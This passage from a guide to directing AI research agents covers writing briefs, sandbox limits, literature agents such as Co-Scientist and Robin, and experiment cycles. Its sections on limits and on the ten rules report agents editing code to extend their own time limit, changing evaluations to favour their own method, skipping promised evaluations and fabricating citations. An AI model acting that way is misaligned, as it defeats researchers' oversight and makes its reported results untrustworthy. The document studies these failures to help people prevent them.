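A researcher can prevent many misunderstandings before a run begins, mainly by writing a brief, the written instructions for one project. The brief covers what the researcher wants to know, how to measure the answer, what the agent may use and what it must leave alone.

### The handover, step by step

In the start-up procedure that Zimmer and colleagues use in Berlin, the researcher begins by filling a project folder with three kinds of material:

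- the research question, with any hypotheses and the criteria for evaluating an answer
- the tools, methods and data, including the computing resources
- prior work, such as code, notes, references and early results

Zimmer and colleagues found it especially useful to give an agent working code and a write-up of the problem that covers approaches they had already tried. An agent may well repeat failed attempts if it has no record of them.

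The researcher then starts the agent inside its sandbox and runs a set-up command, which prompts the agent to ask about the goal, the evaluation metrics, the constraints and the computing budget. The agent explores the files and writes what it has learned into an instruction file that already contains the group's general rules for running experiments. *Research Agent Instructions*, a copy of that file, ends with a blank project template with fields for the exact command that computes the main metric, the baseline value, everything that must not change, the smallest scale at which a result counts, and the files the agent must not modify.

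Finally, the agent drafts a plan and creates a report file and a to-do list. The researcher approves the plan or asks for changes. After approval, the agent works alone unless something unexpected happens or the plan has to change.

Zimmer and colleagues advise researchers to give as much detail as they can, but two studies of software projects suggest that some kinds of detail don't help. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested similar instruction files on four coding agents. The agents mostly followed the files, but they took more steps and cost more to run, and their success rate did not change significantly. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no clear effect on correctness in 288 runs, because the agents failed for lack of programming skill, not lack of knowledge about the project.

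These results probably don't apply to every part of a research brief. In the software tasks, the agent was given a defined problem, and hidden tests determined whether it had solved it. In research, the researcher has to define the problem and decide how to check the solution. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* sensibly recommends writing down only what the agent cannot find in the code. The agent can find the folder structure itself, for example, but it can't learn that last month's results came from a faulty script unless the researcher tells it.

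### Where meaning gets lost

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a "goal-plan-execution gap". An agent can go wrong when it turns a goal into a plan or when it turns the plan into actions. If a researcher asks whether one optimizer is better than another, an agent might plan to compare them at a single learning rate (the size of each training step). That is a reasonable reading of the request, but the comparison could favour whichever optimizer suits that rate.

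An example of the gap between plan and execution comes from a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the team discovered the problem only by examining how the agent had reached it.

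Meaning also gets lost before the agent starts, when the researcher leaves something out. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured the effect by removing information from 48 computer tasks. They ran five models in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. These are the results for complete instructions and for instructions with one type of information missing:

| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Finished it within the rules |
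|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% |

The zero is not very surprising, since an agent can hardly obey a rule it was never given. Agents finished just as many tasks without the constraints as with them, which is the more useful finding. When a constraint is missing, the agent produces finished work that breaks a rule, and this is harder to notice than the unfinished work that usually results from a missing goal. These were general computer tasks with a five-minute limit, so the percentages are weak evidence about research.

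Researchers can't rely on the agent to ask for missing information. When information was missing or ambiguous, agents asked for clarification in only about 9–11% of runs in three of the harnesses and 27% in the fourth. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering those questions would have raised success by 24 percentage points where the goal was missing, but by only about 3 where the constraints were missing. *LHAW* (2026) also concludes that agents lack robust ways to recognise missing information and to judge when a question is worth the interruption. However, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that excess questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result. The Berlin procedure deals with part of this problem by scheduling the questions at the start, when an interruption does little harm.

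### Limits and guidance

Steering means shaping an agent's task, limits and permissions before it runs. Passi and Singh divide it into configuration and guidance. Configuration determines which directories and outside services the agent can reach, how much computing time it can use, and which actions need a person's approval. Guidance shapes what the agent does within those limits. The researcher can provide background and partial solutions, break a large task into smaller ones, and revise the plan together with the agent.

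Software can enforce a limit, while guidance works only if the agent follows it. The two are easy to confuse because a researcher can write both in the same file. In the Berlin set-up, the sandbox stops the agent from reaching files outside the project. But the agent can write to the project folder, so a list of off-limits files inside that folder is only guidance unless the researcher makes those files read-only.

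A limit also fails if the agent can change it. Passi and Singh recall that when experiments by The AI Scientist ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A job scheduler outside the sandbox would have stopped the experiments regardless of the edit.

Approval points don't work overnight if nobody is there to respond, so the Berlin software has an option that approves every command automatically. Zimmer and colleagues note that this option does not weaken how well the sandbox isolates files. A researcher who uses it can no longer refuse individual commands and has to decide in advance which actions to block.

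It is hard to know how much guidance to give an agent. With too little, the agent has to invent the method, and with too much, the researcher has already done most of the work. The biology team argued about this while designing tests for agents, because a very full prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In ordinary research nobody minds if the agent gets help, but writing a full prompt still takes the researcher's time. In one small experiment, the team's agent did a little worse with a minimal prompt and used more tokens with a full one.

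### One brief, written twice

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether weight decay helps Muon, one of the questions that came up in the Berlin optimizer project. A weak brief might be:

> Find out whether weight decay improves Muon. Use the code in this folder and write up the results.

A strong brief for the same experiment might be:

| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Question | Does adding weight decay to Muon lower perplexity on our 124-million-parameter model? |
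| Measure | Perplexity after 10,000 training steps, using the existing evaluation script. |
| Tuning | Try weight decay of 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, each at the same three learning rates. Use the tuning data to pick the best setting with weight decay and the best without. |
| Final test | Train both settings with the same five new random seeds. Score each run once on the test data. |
| Decision rule | Report an improvement only if weight decay wins on all five seeds and lowers average perplexity by at least 1%. |
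| Keep fixed | Model, training data, number of steps, batch size and evaluation script. |
| Known problem | Our last attempt also applied weight decay to the embedding layer. Apply it only to the matrices that Muon updates. |
| Limits | 60 GPU-hours. Write only to the runs folder. Ask before installing software or changing anything on the fixed list. |
| Stop | After the 22 planned runs, or when the budget runs out. If a run crashes, fix the bug and repeat it. |
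| Report | List every run, including failures, and every departure from this brief. |

Under the weak brief, an agent could tune the version with weight decay carefully and compare it with an untuned baseline. It could train for fewer steps to save time, or stop at the first seed that shows a gain. It could also change the evaluation. An agent in Berlin once reduced the number of evaluation samples for speed, which happened to give its method an unfair advantage. None of this would violate the weak brief, and a reader of the final report might not notice.

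The strong brief forbids all of these. It also addresses a subtler problem. The tuning stage tries nine settings with weight decay and only three without, so weight decay has more chances to do well by luck. The final comparison uses new seeds and separate test data, so a lucky tuning result doesn't count. If weight decay made no difference, it would win on all five seeds only about one time in 32.

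An agent can still do what its brief forbids. The researcher can enforce part of the brief by making the evaluation script read-only, keeping the test data outside the sandbox until tuning is over, and setting the budget limit in the scheduler. The rest depends on the agent following instructions, but if a rule is clear, a person can at least check the work against it.

An experiment can still go wrong when the agent follows the brief perfectly. The agent's code for weight decay may contain a bug that doesn't crash the program. The three learning rates may all be poor choices for one of the two versions. The answer may hold only for this model. In another Berlin project, an agent studied the order in which a compression method processes a model's weights. A better order lowered perplexity by 20% on one small model, but the reduction ranged from 0.1% to 74% across the models the agent tried.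 If the brief had named only the small model, the answer would have been correct for that model but misleading about others.

The strong brief also rules out some discoveries. The original Berlin agent, which had a more open question, found that rescaling alone improved perplexity by about 3%, compared with about 2% for weight decay alone. An agent following the strong brief would have missed the larger gain.

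### What good direction takes

Writing the strong brief requires knowing the subject, including, for example, that a useless method can look good if it is tuned more than the methods it is compared with. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, gives some idea of how much such knowledge matters. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions.

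A model read each session and rated the user's expertise in the task. A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved the goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28–33%. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice.

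A background in programming mattered much less. People in software occupations reached verified success in 30% of sessions, and everyone else in 26%. Most of the benefit of expertise came from moving from novice to intermediate, which suggests working knowledge of the subject is enough to direct an agent on most of these tasks.

The study can't show that expertise caused the success. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type, value and subject, but a model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcripts. The model judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a user could look less expert because the session went badly. Few of the sessions were research projects, and deep expertise may matter more in research than these figures suggest, because it is most valuable where there are no tests to pass.

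In *pAI/MSc*, Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) set the goal of taking a strong hypothesis to a serious academic manuscript in at most ten "steers", which are deliberate human interventions that change the direction, constraints or scope of a run. In their experience, getting from an idea to a solid paper on machine-learning theory often took around a thousand prompts, if it was possible at all. By comparison, a physics paper included in Harvard Physics' *Links*, a list of projects that use agents, took 270 sessions with Claude Code.

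Abdelmoneum and colleagues built a system of 23 specialised agents to pursue this goal. Three of them debate the research plan from competing points of view, and the system is meant to stop and request a steer when further work seems likely to add little. When they described the system in March 2026, they had not tested the goal of ten steers, so it is a design target with no measured success rate. They said the next milestone was a stronger evaluation, which should include repeated runs, a log of every human intervention and expert assessment of the manuscripts.

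The number of steers is also an incomplete measure of effort. A one-line correction and a two-page brief each count as one steer, and a researcher might spend a week reading between steers. Abdelmoneum and colleagues propose cutting the total instruction to roughly a thousand tokens, perhaps 750 words, and the strong brief above would use a good part of that. They leave people to judge novelty and correctness and to decide whether to publish, and the number of steers doesn't include any of that work.

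### When the end is not defined

Instructions work best when the researcher can describe the finished result. Abdelmoneum and colleagues point to autoresearch, a program that repeatedly edits a single training file, runs it for at most five minutes and checks one score. The task is narrow, feedback is fast and evaluation is automatic. They argue that academic research, especially theory, meets all three conditions less well, because the possibilities are open-ended and the importance of a result may become clear only years later.

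In open-ended research, the researcher can choose a direction but can't say in advance what the agent should find. For example, a group in Berlin was working on pruning, which shrinks a neural network by removing some of its weights. Their method for choosing which weights to remove sometimes failed badly, so they asked an agent to find out why, fix or replace the method, and beat existing ones. The agent found that the method was mathematically flawed. It also found that pruning weakened some parts of each layer far more than others, and it wrote a ten-line correction that restored the balance. The correction reduced perplexity by 18–50% across five model sizes.

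The correction adjusts the weights that remain and doesn't change how to choose which ones to remove. An agent asked only for a better way to choose might therefore have ignored the imbalance. But if the brief lets an agent follow anything interesting, the agent has no reason to stop and no way to tell a useful detour from a waste of time.

The steps an agent takes matter more when it explores freely than when it tests a fixed list of settings. With a fixed list, the researcher can see from the results whether any settings are missing. An agent that explores freely may abandon a promising idea because of a bug, and its final report will cover only the ideas it kept. A brief can require the agent to record why it dropped each idea and to report back after a day, but the researcher still has to judge those reasons.

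A workable compromise is to use two briefs. The first sets firm limits and a short deadline but leaves the method open, and its results count only as leads. If a lead looks promising, the researcher writes a strong brief to test it on new data. In the pruning project, the first brief would be for investigating the failure and the second for testing the correction.

### Approving the plan

The person responsible for the result should approve the plan and needs to know the subject well enough to recognise a bad comparison. Passi and Singh argue that organisations should assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. A second agent can look for gaps in the plan, but the responsible person should still approve it.

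The approver should read the instruction file as well as the plan, because the agent has rewritten the question there in its own words and will work from that version. The approver should look for decisions the researcher never made, such as a choice of baseline or a rule for discarding failed runs. They should also run the evaluation command on the baseline to see whether it gives the expected value, and check that the sandbox enforces the limits in the brief.

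The researcher has to fix the measure, baseline, test data, decision rule, stopping point and rules for excluding runs before anyone sees a result. Scientists who work with human subjects often do this by preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends the same for studies in which agents are the subjects, and warns against stopping when the results look good, switching to a different outcome, and reporting only some of the findings. An agent that conducts research can do all three, and it can try dozens of variations in a night.

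The researcher should keep a dated copy of the approved plan where the agent can't edit it. If the plan has to change, for instance because the chosen measure turns out to be faulty, the researcher can approve a dated amendment, treat the results so far as exploratory, and test the new plan on data that neither the researcher nor the agent has used.

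## Searching the literature and proposing hypotheses

Before anyone can approve a plan, someone has to find out what is already known and choose an idea to test. An agent can now read hundreds of papers and propose dozens of hypotheses in a few hours. It is harder to know whether the agent understood the papers, what it missed, and which ideas deserve an experiment.

### How an agent reads the literature

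A literature agent first turns the researcher's question into search queries. It sends these to a search engine or database, opens the papers it can access, and picks out passages that seem relevant. A language model summarises what the passages say about the question, and the agent uses the best summaries to write an answer with citations. If the answer has gaps, the agent can search again or follow the references in the papers it has found.

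Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe Robin, a drug-discovery system with two such agents. Crow writes short summaries and Falcon writes long reports. Both can search papers, clinical trial reports and Open Targets, a database that links diseases to possible drug targets. Given the name of a disease, Robin writes general questions about it and Crow answers them. A model then uses Crow's answers to propose hypotheses.

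This process can lose information at every step. The search covers only papers the agent can access, and a retrieved passage may leave out a caveat that appears two pages later. The model proposing hypotheses receives a summary instead of the paper, so it can easily treat a finding about one strain of mouse as true of the disease in general.

### Co-Scientist's tournament of ideas

Co-Scientist is Google DeepMind's newer name for AI co-scientist. (It is not related to Coscientist, the chemistry system from 2023.) A researcher states a goal in ordinary language and can add documents or hypotheses. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes seven types of agent, all based on the company's Gemini model:

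1. A supervisor agent breaks the goal into steps and coordinates the other agents, many of which run in parallel.
2. A generation agent proposes hypotheses based on literature and data.
3. A proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, so that the system covers a wide range of ideas.
4. A reflection agent reviews hypotheses for correctness, quality and novelty, as a peer reviewer would.
5. A ranking agent runs the "tournament of ideas", which compares hypotheses two at a time and includes simulated scientific debates.
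6. An evolution agent refines and combines the top-ranked hypotheses.
7. A meta-review agent draws lessons from the debates to improve the system's work, and writes the final proposal for the researcher.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each hypothesis has a rating, R, and the gap between two ratings gives the expected chance that one will beat the other. In the usual chess version, this is:

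P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

After each comparison, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. Suppose hypothesis A has 1,200 points, B has 1,400, and at most 32 points can be transferred per comparison. A has about a 24% chance of winning. If A wins, it takes about 24 points from B, but if B wins, it takes about 8 from A. After many comparisons, the ratings settle into a ranking, even if some pairs are never compared.

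In Co-Scientist, a language model compares hypotheses and picks the winners. A high rating therefore means that the model often picked a hypothesis over others, which doesn't make the hypothesis probably true. Google DeepMind reports that most of the system's computation goes into checking hypotheses against literature and data. These checks can find conflicts with known results, but they can't show that an untested hypothesis is right.

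Robin ranks its ideas in a similar tournament, and Ghareeb and colleagues compared its judge with human experts. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten. When given the same pair again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time and the experts 61%. Random choices would match 50% of the time, so the experts probably had no firm preference between many of the pairs. The judge's prompt was itself based on comparisons by experts. The agreement shows that a model can imitate experts' preferences, but not that the model or the experts can pick drugs that work.

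### What the laboratory tests found

Nature published papers on both systems on 19 May 2026. The models behind them are old by late-2026 standards. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Co-Scientist used Gemini 2.0, and Robin used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

In one study, researchers asked Co-Scientist which existing drugs might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Eye on AI* reports that a panel of 30 experts assessed the proposals. After the experts had selected the most promising, the team tested five drugs on leukaemia cells, and three were active. That result is hard to judge without knowing how five drugs chosen by other means would have done. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) suggests concluding only that the system, guided by experts, generated candidates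 that laboratory tests supported. These tests do not show whether any of the drugs would help patients.

*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared drug targets proposed by Co-Scientist with targets chosen by a scientist. The team asked Co-Scientist about the role of epigenomic changes, which affect how active genes are without altering the DNA sequence, in liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver. Co-Scientist proposed three proteins as drug targets. Gary Peltz, a Stanford scientist and co-author, chose two others after a literature review. The team tested drugs against all five on tiny lab-grown models of human liver tissue. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's targets blocked fibrosis, while the drug against the third failed and was toxic. Neither of Peltz's targets worked, although drugs against one of them had reduced fibrosis in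 two mouse models.

This result favours Co-Scientist, but five targets is a small sample. If two of the five targets work, a random choice of three would include both 30% of the time. The paper also reports that vorinostat, one of the successful drugs, reduced certain structural changes in the cells' chromatin (DNA and the proteins that package it) by 91%. That number is easy to mistake for a 91% reduction in scarring.

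FutureHouse, which built Robin, applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten disease mechanisms to study. The mechanism it ranked highest was phagocytosis, in which retinal cells engulf and clear away debris. It then reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs that might boost this process. The 30 drugs form 435 possible pairs, so the judge compared a random sample of 300. The researchers selected the top five candidates, one of which was a combination of two compounds, and ran the experiments. They used fluorescent beads instead of the retinal material Robin had suggested, because the beads were available.

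A compound called Y-27632 increased phagocytosis, and Robin used the results to propose more drugs. The researchers tested ten of these. The best was ripasudil, which has the same mechanism as Y-27632 and which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma. Robin's data-analysis agent found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, but a human analysis found only a 1.75-fold increase. Both analyses showed an effect, but their estimates of its size differ so much that quoting only the larger one would be misleading.

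In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) report ten candidates in the first round, not five. Their May 2026 update adds that the Nature version includes tests in cells taken directly from human retinas, and a second proposed drug, KL001, which would work by altering the cells' daily rhythm. FutureHouse estimates that Robin cut the work of preparing for an experiment from more than 300 hours to less than two. None of this work included patients, and Nature Asia notes that both teams' proposed treatments still need preclinical and clinical testing.

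### The Imperial College test

The best-known test of Co-Scientist took place at Imperial College London, where José Penadés, Tiago Dias da Costa and their colleagues study how bacteria exchange DNA. They were working on cf-PICIs, mobile pieces of DNA found in many species of bacteria. A cf-PICI can make its own protein shell, but it needs a tail to inject its DNA into a new cell. The team's experiments showed that cf-PICIs take tails from various phages (viruses that infect bacteria), which lets them enter more species.

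This result was still unpublished in 2024, when the team asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs spread between species. Levey explains in *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the team chose a question they had already answered because validating a new hypothesis could take years. Co-Scientist returned five hypotheses within two days, and the one it ranked first matched the team's result. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) add in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that some of the five opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

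Much of the answer was already in print. Penadés has said that everything was already published, "but in different bits". Horizons' *Large language models* reports that the system received the team's research question, introduction and reference list. It also had the team's 2023 paper showing that cf-PICIs steal phage tails. At that time, the researchers thought the tails came only from phages infecting the same cell. The team later discovered that cf-PICIs can also pick up tails floating outside cells, which explained how cf-PICIs reach new species.

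The test therefore shows that Co-Scientist could combine published findings into the right explanation, which the researchers had taken longer to reach. They may have been slower because they assumed the tails had to come from the same cell and Co-Scientist did not. Avoiding such assumptions would be useful, since other researchers have blind spots too. But the people had already done some of the hardest work by asking a good question and collecting the relevant references. Dias da Costa mentions finding the right question as one of the things that take scientists considerable time.

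The team spent much of its ten years on experiments to show that the hypothesis was true. Co-Scientist ran no experiments, so the comparison journalists often make between its two days and the team's ten years is unfair. Still, Penadés thinks that having the idea at the start would have saved his team years.

A single question can't show how often the system would succeed on others, or how much it depended on the 2023 paper. Repeating the test without that paper would help measure that dependence. *ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) takes a similar approach, having models propose hypotheses as they receive progressively more information about a problem. A system that finds the answer only when it has a paper that nearly states it is mostly good at reading, which is still valuable but less than the headline claims suggest.

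### How the search goes wrong

Agents sometimes cite papers that don't exist. *Transect* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents, cites Mohammad Samar Ansari's classification of 100 fabricated citations at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Fabricated references can therefore get into serious research, but we can't calculate an error rate for agents from this count without knowing how many citations were genuine and how many of the fabricated ones came from agents. Reliable error rates for current literature agents are scarce.

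A program can catch most invented papers by looking up each title and identifier. Catching a citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim is harder because someone has to read the source, so few studies check for this on a large scale. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes a better way to test for it, in which four experts judged 375 statements from encyclopedia articles about genes without knowing whether each came from Wikipedia or from PaperQA2, the agent Crow and Falcon are based on.

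One wrong citation can do a lot of damage. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead Co-Scientist, warns in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) that one hallucinated claim on page 10 can invalidate an entire output. In a multi-agent system, later agents may treat such a claim as established, and its origin is hard to trace. Ding and colleagues cite benchmarks on which even frontier models were only about 14% accurate at identifying the step where a multi-agent run failed.

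A summary can be misleading even if every citation is correct, because the agent may have missed studies that disagree. If four of the 20 papers on a question contradict the hypothesis, an agent that finds only the other 16 has found 80% of the literature, but its summary will show no disagreement. Measuring omissions requires knowing which papers the agent should have found. A related approach is to ask the agent to find contradictions, as in a test included in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, where PaperQA2 searched for evidence against claims from 93 biology papers. Success on this test shows that an agent can find opposing evidence when told to look for it, but the agent may still not do so when asked for a summary.

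Searches can't find some contrary evidence, because researchers often don't publish failed experiments. Clinical Laboratory International reports that the Co-Scientist and Robin papers both call for better access to negative and unpublished results. An agent that reads only published work will tend to overrate ideas that several laboratories have abandoned without publishing their results.

An agent's own hypothesis can bias what it retrieves. If it searches for "ROCK inhibitors increase phagocytosis", it will mostly find papers that support that idea, and it may then mistake the number of papers for strong evidence. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a system designed to reduce this kind of self-confirmation. Some agents propose research questions, and another agent with a separate context evaluates them. This should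 help because the evaluator hasn't already committed to the idea. But if the agents use the same model, they may share mistaken beliefs, and if they work from the same search results, they will all miss what the search left out.

The same problem can persist after an experiment. *Position* (2026) argues that current coding agents, working on simulated discovery tasks, sometimes defend general claims that their own data contradict. They may be no more careful with other people's data.

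Agents also present old ideas as new. To check novelty, an agent searches for earlier work and reports that it found none, so every weakness in its search makes ideas look more original. For example, it may miss early papers on a drug because they use only a laboratory code. Robin's main finding shows that novelty can be hard to judge even after a careful search. One earlier paper had already shown that Y-27632 improves phagocytosis in retinal cells from human donors, and other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of macular degeneration. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the FutureHouse team says it knows of no earlier proposal to use these drugs for the dry form, while some critics called the idea obvious in retrospect. Both could be right, since the team linked known facts in a way that was apparently new but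 required only a small step.

### Cheap ideas and slow tests

*Conjecture Machines*, which Google DeepMind published in July 2026, argues that agents have made hypotheses abundant and cheap, while testing them remains slow and costly. Cells take time to grow, and reactions take time to finish. Many scientists already struggle to get time in experimental facilities, and more hypotheses will lengthen the wait. The essay therefore calls for governments to invest in existing facilities and automated laboratories. It treats mathematics and computer science as partial exceptions, because a computer can often do the checking.

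The obvious reply is that agents can also help to choose what to test, and a better choice saves tests. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let g be the time needed to produce a hypothesis, t the time needed to test it, and p the share of tested hypotheses that turn out to be right. The average amount of work per confirmed hypothesis is:

(g + t) / p

Suppose it takes 10 days to develop a hypothesis and 30 days to test it, and one in ten is right. Each success takes 400 days of work. If agents eliminate the time spent developing hypotheses, that falls to 300 days. If they instead double the share that are right, it falls to 200. Producing more hypotheses of the same quality doesn't reduce the time per success. Ranking hypotheses is therefore more valuable than generating them faster when tests are slow, but it can't remove the bottleneck, because even a perfect ranking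 would leave 30 days of testing for every success.

Google DeepMind accepts part of this reply, noting in its essay that most scientists already have plenty of ideas and struggle to know which to pursue. The disagreement is about how much agents raise p. They could also lower it, because a language model can write a persuasive rationale for almost any hypothesis, which may make it harder for a researcher to tell weak ideas from strong ones.

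Researchers could settle much of this by testing three groups of hypotheses about the same question: those an agent ranked highest, a random selection from the same agent's list, and those that experts chose without the agent. The people running the tests would not know which group a hypothesis came from. If the top-ranked hypotheses did no better than the random ones, the ranking would not reduce the number of tests needed. If they did better than the random ones but only as well as the experts' choices, the agent would save the experts' time but not laboratory time.

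Such an experiment would need roughly 200 hypotheses in each group to reliably distinguish a success rate of 20% from one of 10%. The liver study compared five targets in total. Testing 200 hypotheses per group is feasible with quick tests on cells but not with clinical trials, so the answer may come first for the hypotheses that are cheapest to test.

Prediction benchmarks provide faster but weaker evidence. *SciPredict* tests how well models predict the outcomes of real experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. It uses papers published after March 2025, so models are less likely to have seen the results in training. In neuroscience, language models have outperformed human experts at predicting results, which supports the idea that models can rank hypotheses well. But published experiments are a biased sample, because somebody thought each was worth running and the result was interesting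 enough to publish. An agent ranking its own proposals has to choose among many ideas that nobody has thought worth testing.

For now, the bottleneck argument has better support. Experiments undoubtedly take time, while the evidence that agents' rankings reduce the number of tests needed comes from a few small studies. Ranking could still matter, since the calculation suggests that even a modest improvement would be worth a lot.

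### What a person has to check

Robin reviewed roughly 550 papers, too many for a researcher to reread, but a hypothesis usually depends on only a few of them. The researcher should ask the agent to list the claims that must be true for the hypothesis to hold and to quote the passage that supports each one. They should then check the species, cell type, dose and effect size in the papers themselves rather than rely on the agent's summaries. For Robin's first successful compound, one paper was the most important source, so these checks might have taken an hour.

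The researcher then looks for what the agent left out. They can start a new session, without the earlier conversation, and ask for the strongest evidence against the hypothesis. It helps to search by mechanism as well as by drug name, include the drug's older names, and check later papers that cite the key sources. Trial registries can reveal studies that ended without a publication. A colleague in the field may know of failed experiments that no agent can find. If the search finds nothing, the report should say where the agent looked instead of calling the idea new.

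A person should choose which hypotheses deserve money and time. An agent's ranking is useful advice, but it usually leaves out factors such as what equipment is free, whether a negative result would teach the group anything, and whether the problem is important enough to spend a year on. The researcher should write down the reasons for the choice before the results arrive. If tests are cheap, it is worth including a few lower-ranked hypotheses, because otherwise the group can't find out whether the agent's top-ranked ones do any better.

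## Running computational experiments

When an experiment runs entirely on a computer, an agent can write the code, start the runs, read the results and decide what to try next. It can test dozens of ideas in the time a researcher would need for a few, but it can also repeat a methodological mistake across those tests, and many such mistakes produce no error message.

### One cycle, step by step

In the Berlin framework, the agent starts work once the researcher has approved the plan, and every experiment then goes through eight steps. If the question is whether weight decay helps Muon, one cycle might go like this:

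1. Explore: the agent reads the code and its own records, and notices that this version of Muon has no weight decay.
2. Plan: it writes down a hypothesis and chooses one thing to change.
3. Implement: it adds weight decay to the optimizer's code.
4. Evaluate: it checks that the program starts, tries a short run, and then trains the model in full.
5. Analyse: it compares the perplexity with the baseline and looks for the reason for any difference.
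6. Record: it adds a subsection to the report with the goal, hypothesis, method, files and lines changed, results, analysis and next steps.
7. Commit: it saves the code in Git, a program that keeps a history of every saved version, with a message giving the experiment's number and main score.
8. Iterate: it updates its to-do list and picks the next experiment.

After the harness clears the agent's context window, the agent rereads these records to see where it left off. It sends the output of training runs to log files and reads only the last few lines, so that the window fills more slowly. Zimmer and colleagues also tried letting the agent decide when to shorten its context, but this didn't help.

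If the report contains a wrong conclusion, the agent will probably build on it after a reset, because it no longer has the details that might have raised doubts. A researcher who checks in during a run should therefore read the analysis of each experiment as well as the scores.

Parallel runs need separate copies of the code, or an edit for one experiment could change another. Git can create these copies, called worktrees, for several agent sessions working on the same project. Each experiment also gets its own graphics processor (GPU), and the agent may send an experiment to another machine only if it doesn't depend on the result of one still running. More than eight hours into one session, a Berlin agent was managing six training runs and three scheduled checks. It used no tokens while it waited, so long runs can cost less than their length suggests.

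### The optimizer study

The Berlin optimizer study, in which the agent looked for ways to improve Muon, shows what this cycle can produce. Muon updates a matrix of weights W in two stages:

M_t = μM_{t−1} + G_t

W_{t+1} = W_t − η · NS(M_t)

Here G is the latest gradient, M accumulates past gradients, μ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and η is the learning rate. NS is Newton–Schulz, a short calculation repeated a few times to even out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. The calculation converges faster if M is already fairly even. The agent's main idea was to rescale M first, so that the same number of repetitions gives a better update.

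The agent found that rescaling and weight decay each helped, then tested them in all four combinations. These are the approximate reductions in perplexity compared with plain Muon:

| | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Without rescaling | 0% | 2% |
| With rescaling | 3% | 5% |

If the two changes work independently, together they should reduce perplexity to 0.97 × 0.98, or about 95%, of its original value, which is what the agent found. Weight decay is a standard technique, so the agent's own idea should be credited with about a 3% reduction, not the full 5%.

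The gains persisted with other random seeds and a wider range of settings. Zimmer and colleagues still don't claim that the method is new, partly because the agent found three related papers (on NorMuon, AdaMuon and Muon+), each with its own way of rescaling.

### The pruning study

In the pruning study, the agent's target was to beat existing methods when removing 60% of the weights. It started by trying to fix the researchers' method for choosing which weights to remove. That method could not be fixed, but the agent instead found a way to correct the remaining weights.

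While looking for the fault in the original method, the agent measured how much each row of a weight matrix contributed to the layer's output before and after pruning. Some rows lost more than half their contribution and others lost less than a tenth. The correction rescales the surviving weights to restore the balance between rows.

Before testing the correction widely, the agent calculated the largest improvement that any adjustment of the surviving weights could give, using a least-squares method that needs much more compute. The simple correction achieved 92% of that improvement, so there was little point in looking for a more elaborate one. Across 27 experiments, the correction helped every model the agent tried, from 125 million to 9 billion parameters, in three model families and with two existing pruning methods.

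The study's one methodological weakness is that the agent measured its progress on the test set of WikiText, a standard collection of text, and Zimmer and colleagues describe no separate data held back for a final test. This would make small gains suspect, but the gains were 18–50% and the correction has no settings to tune, so overfitting to the test set is unlikely to explain them.

The researchers had given the agent the mathematical derivation of their method as well as the code. This probably helped the agent look for the cause of the failure instead of trying one replacement method after another.

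### Ten rules and the failures behind them

Zimmer and colleagues wrote ten rules for their agents, mostly in response to failures they had seen. They prefer rules that a person can check, such as "change exactly one variable per experiment", to general advice such as "be rigorous".

| Rule | Failure behind it |
|---|---|
| Never break a promise | The agent announced a full evaluation and then skipped it |
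| Never manipulate evaluation | It changed the evaluation in a way that favoured its own method |
| Never fabricate citations | Language models invent plausible references |
| Complete all autonomous work before reporting | It kept stopping to ask whether to continue, and dropped ideas as too slow to implement |
| Make it work before moving on | It treated a crash as proof that an idea was bad |
| One variable per experiment | It combined a successful change with a new, untested one |
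| Evaluate in tiers | It could waste time on full tests of minor edits, or reject ideas after tiny trials |
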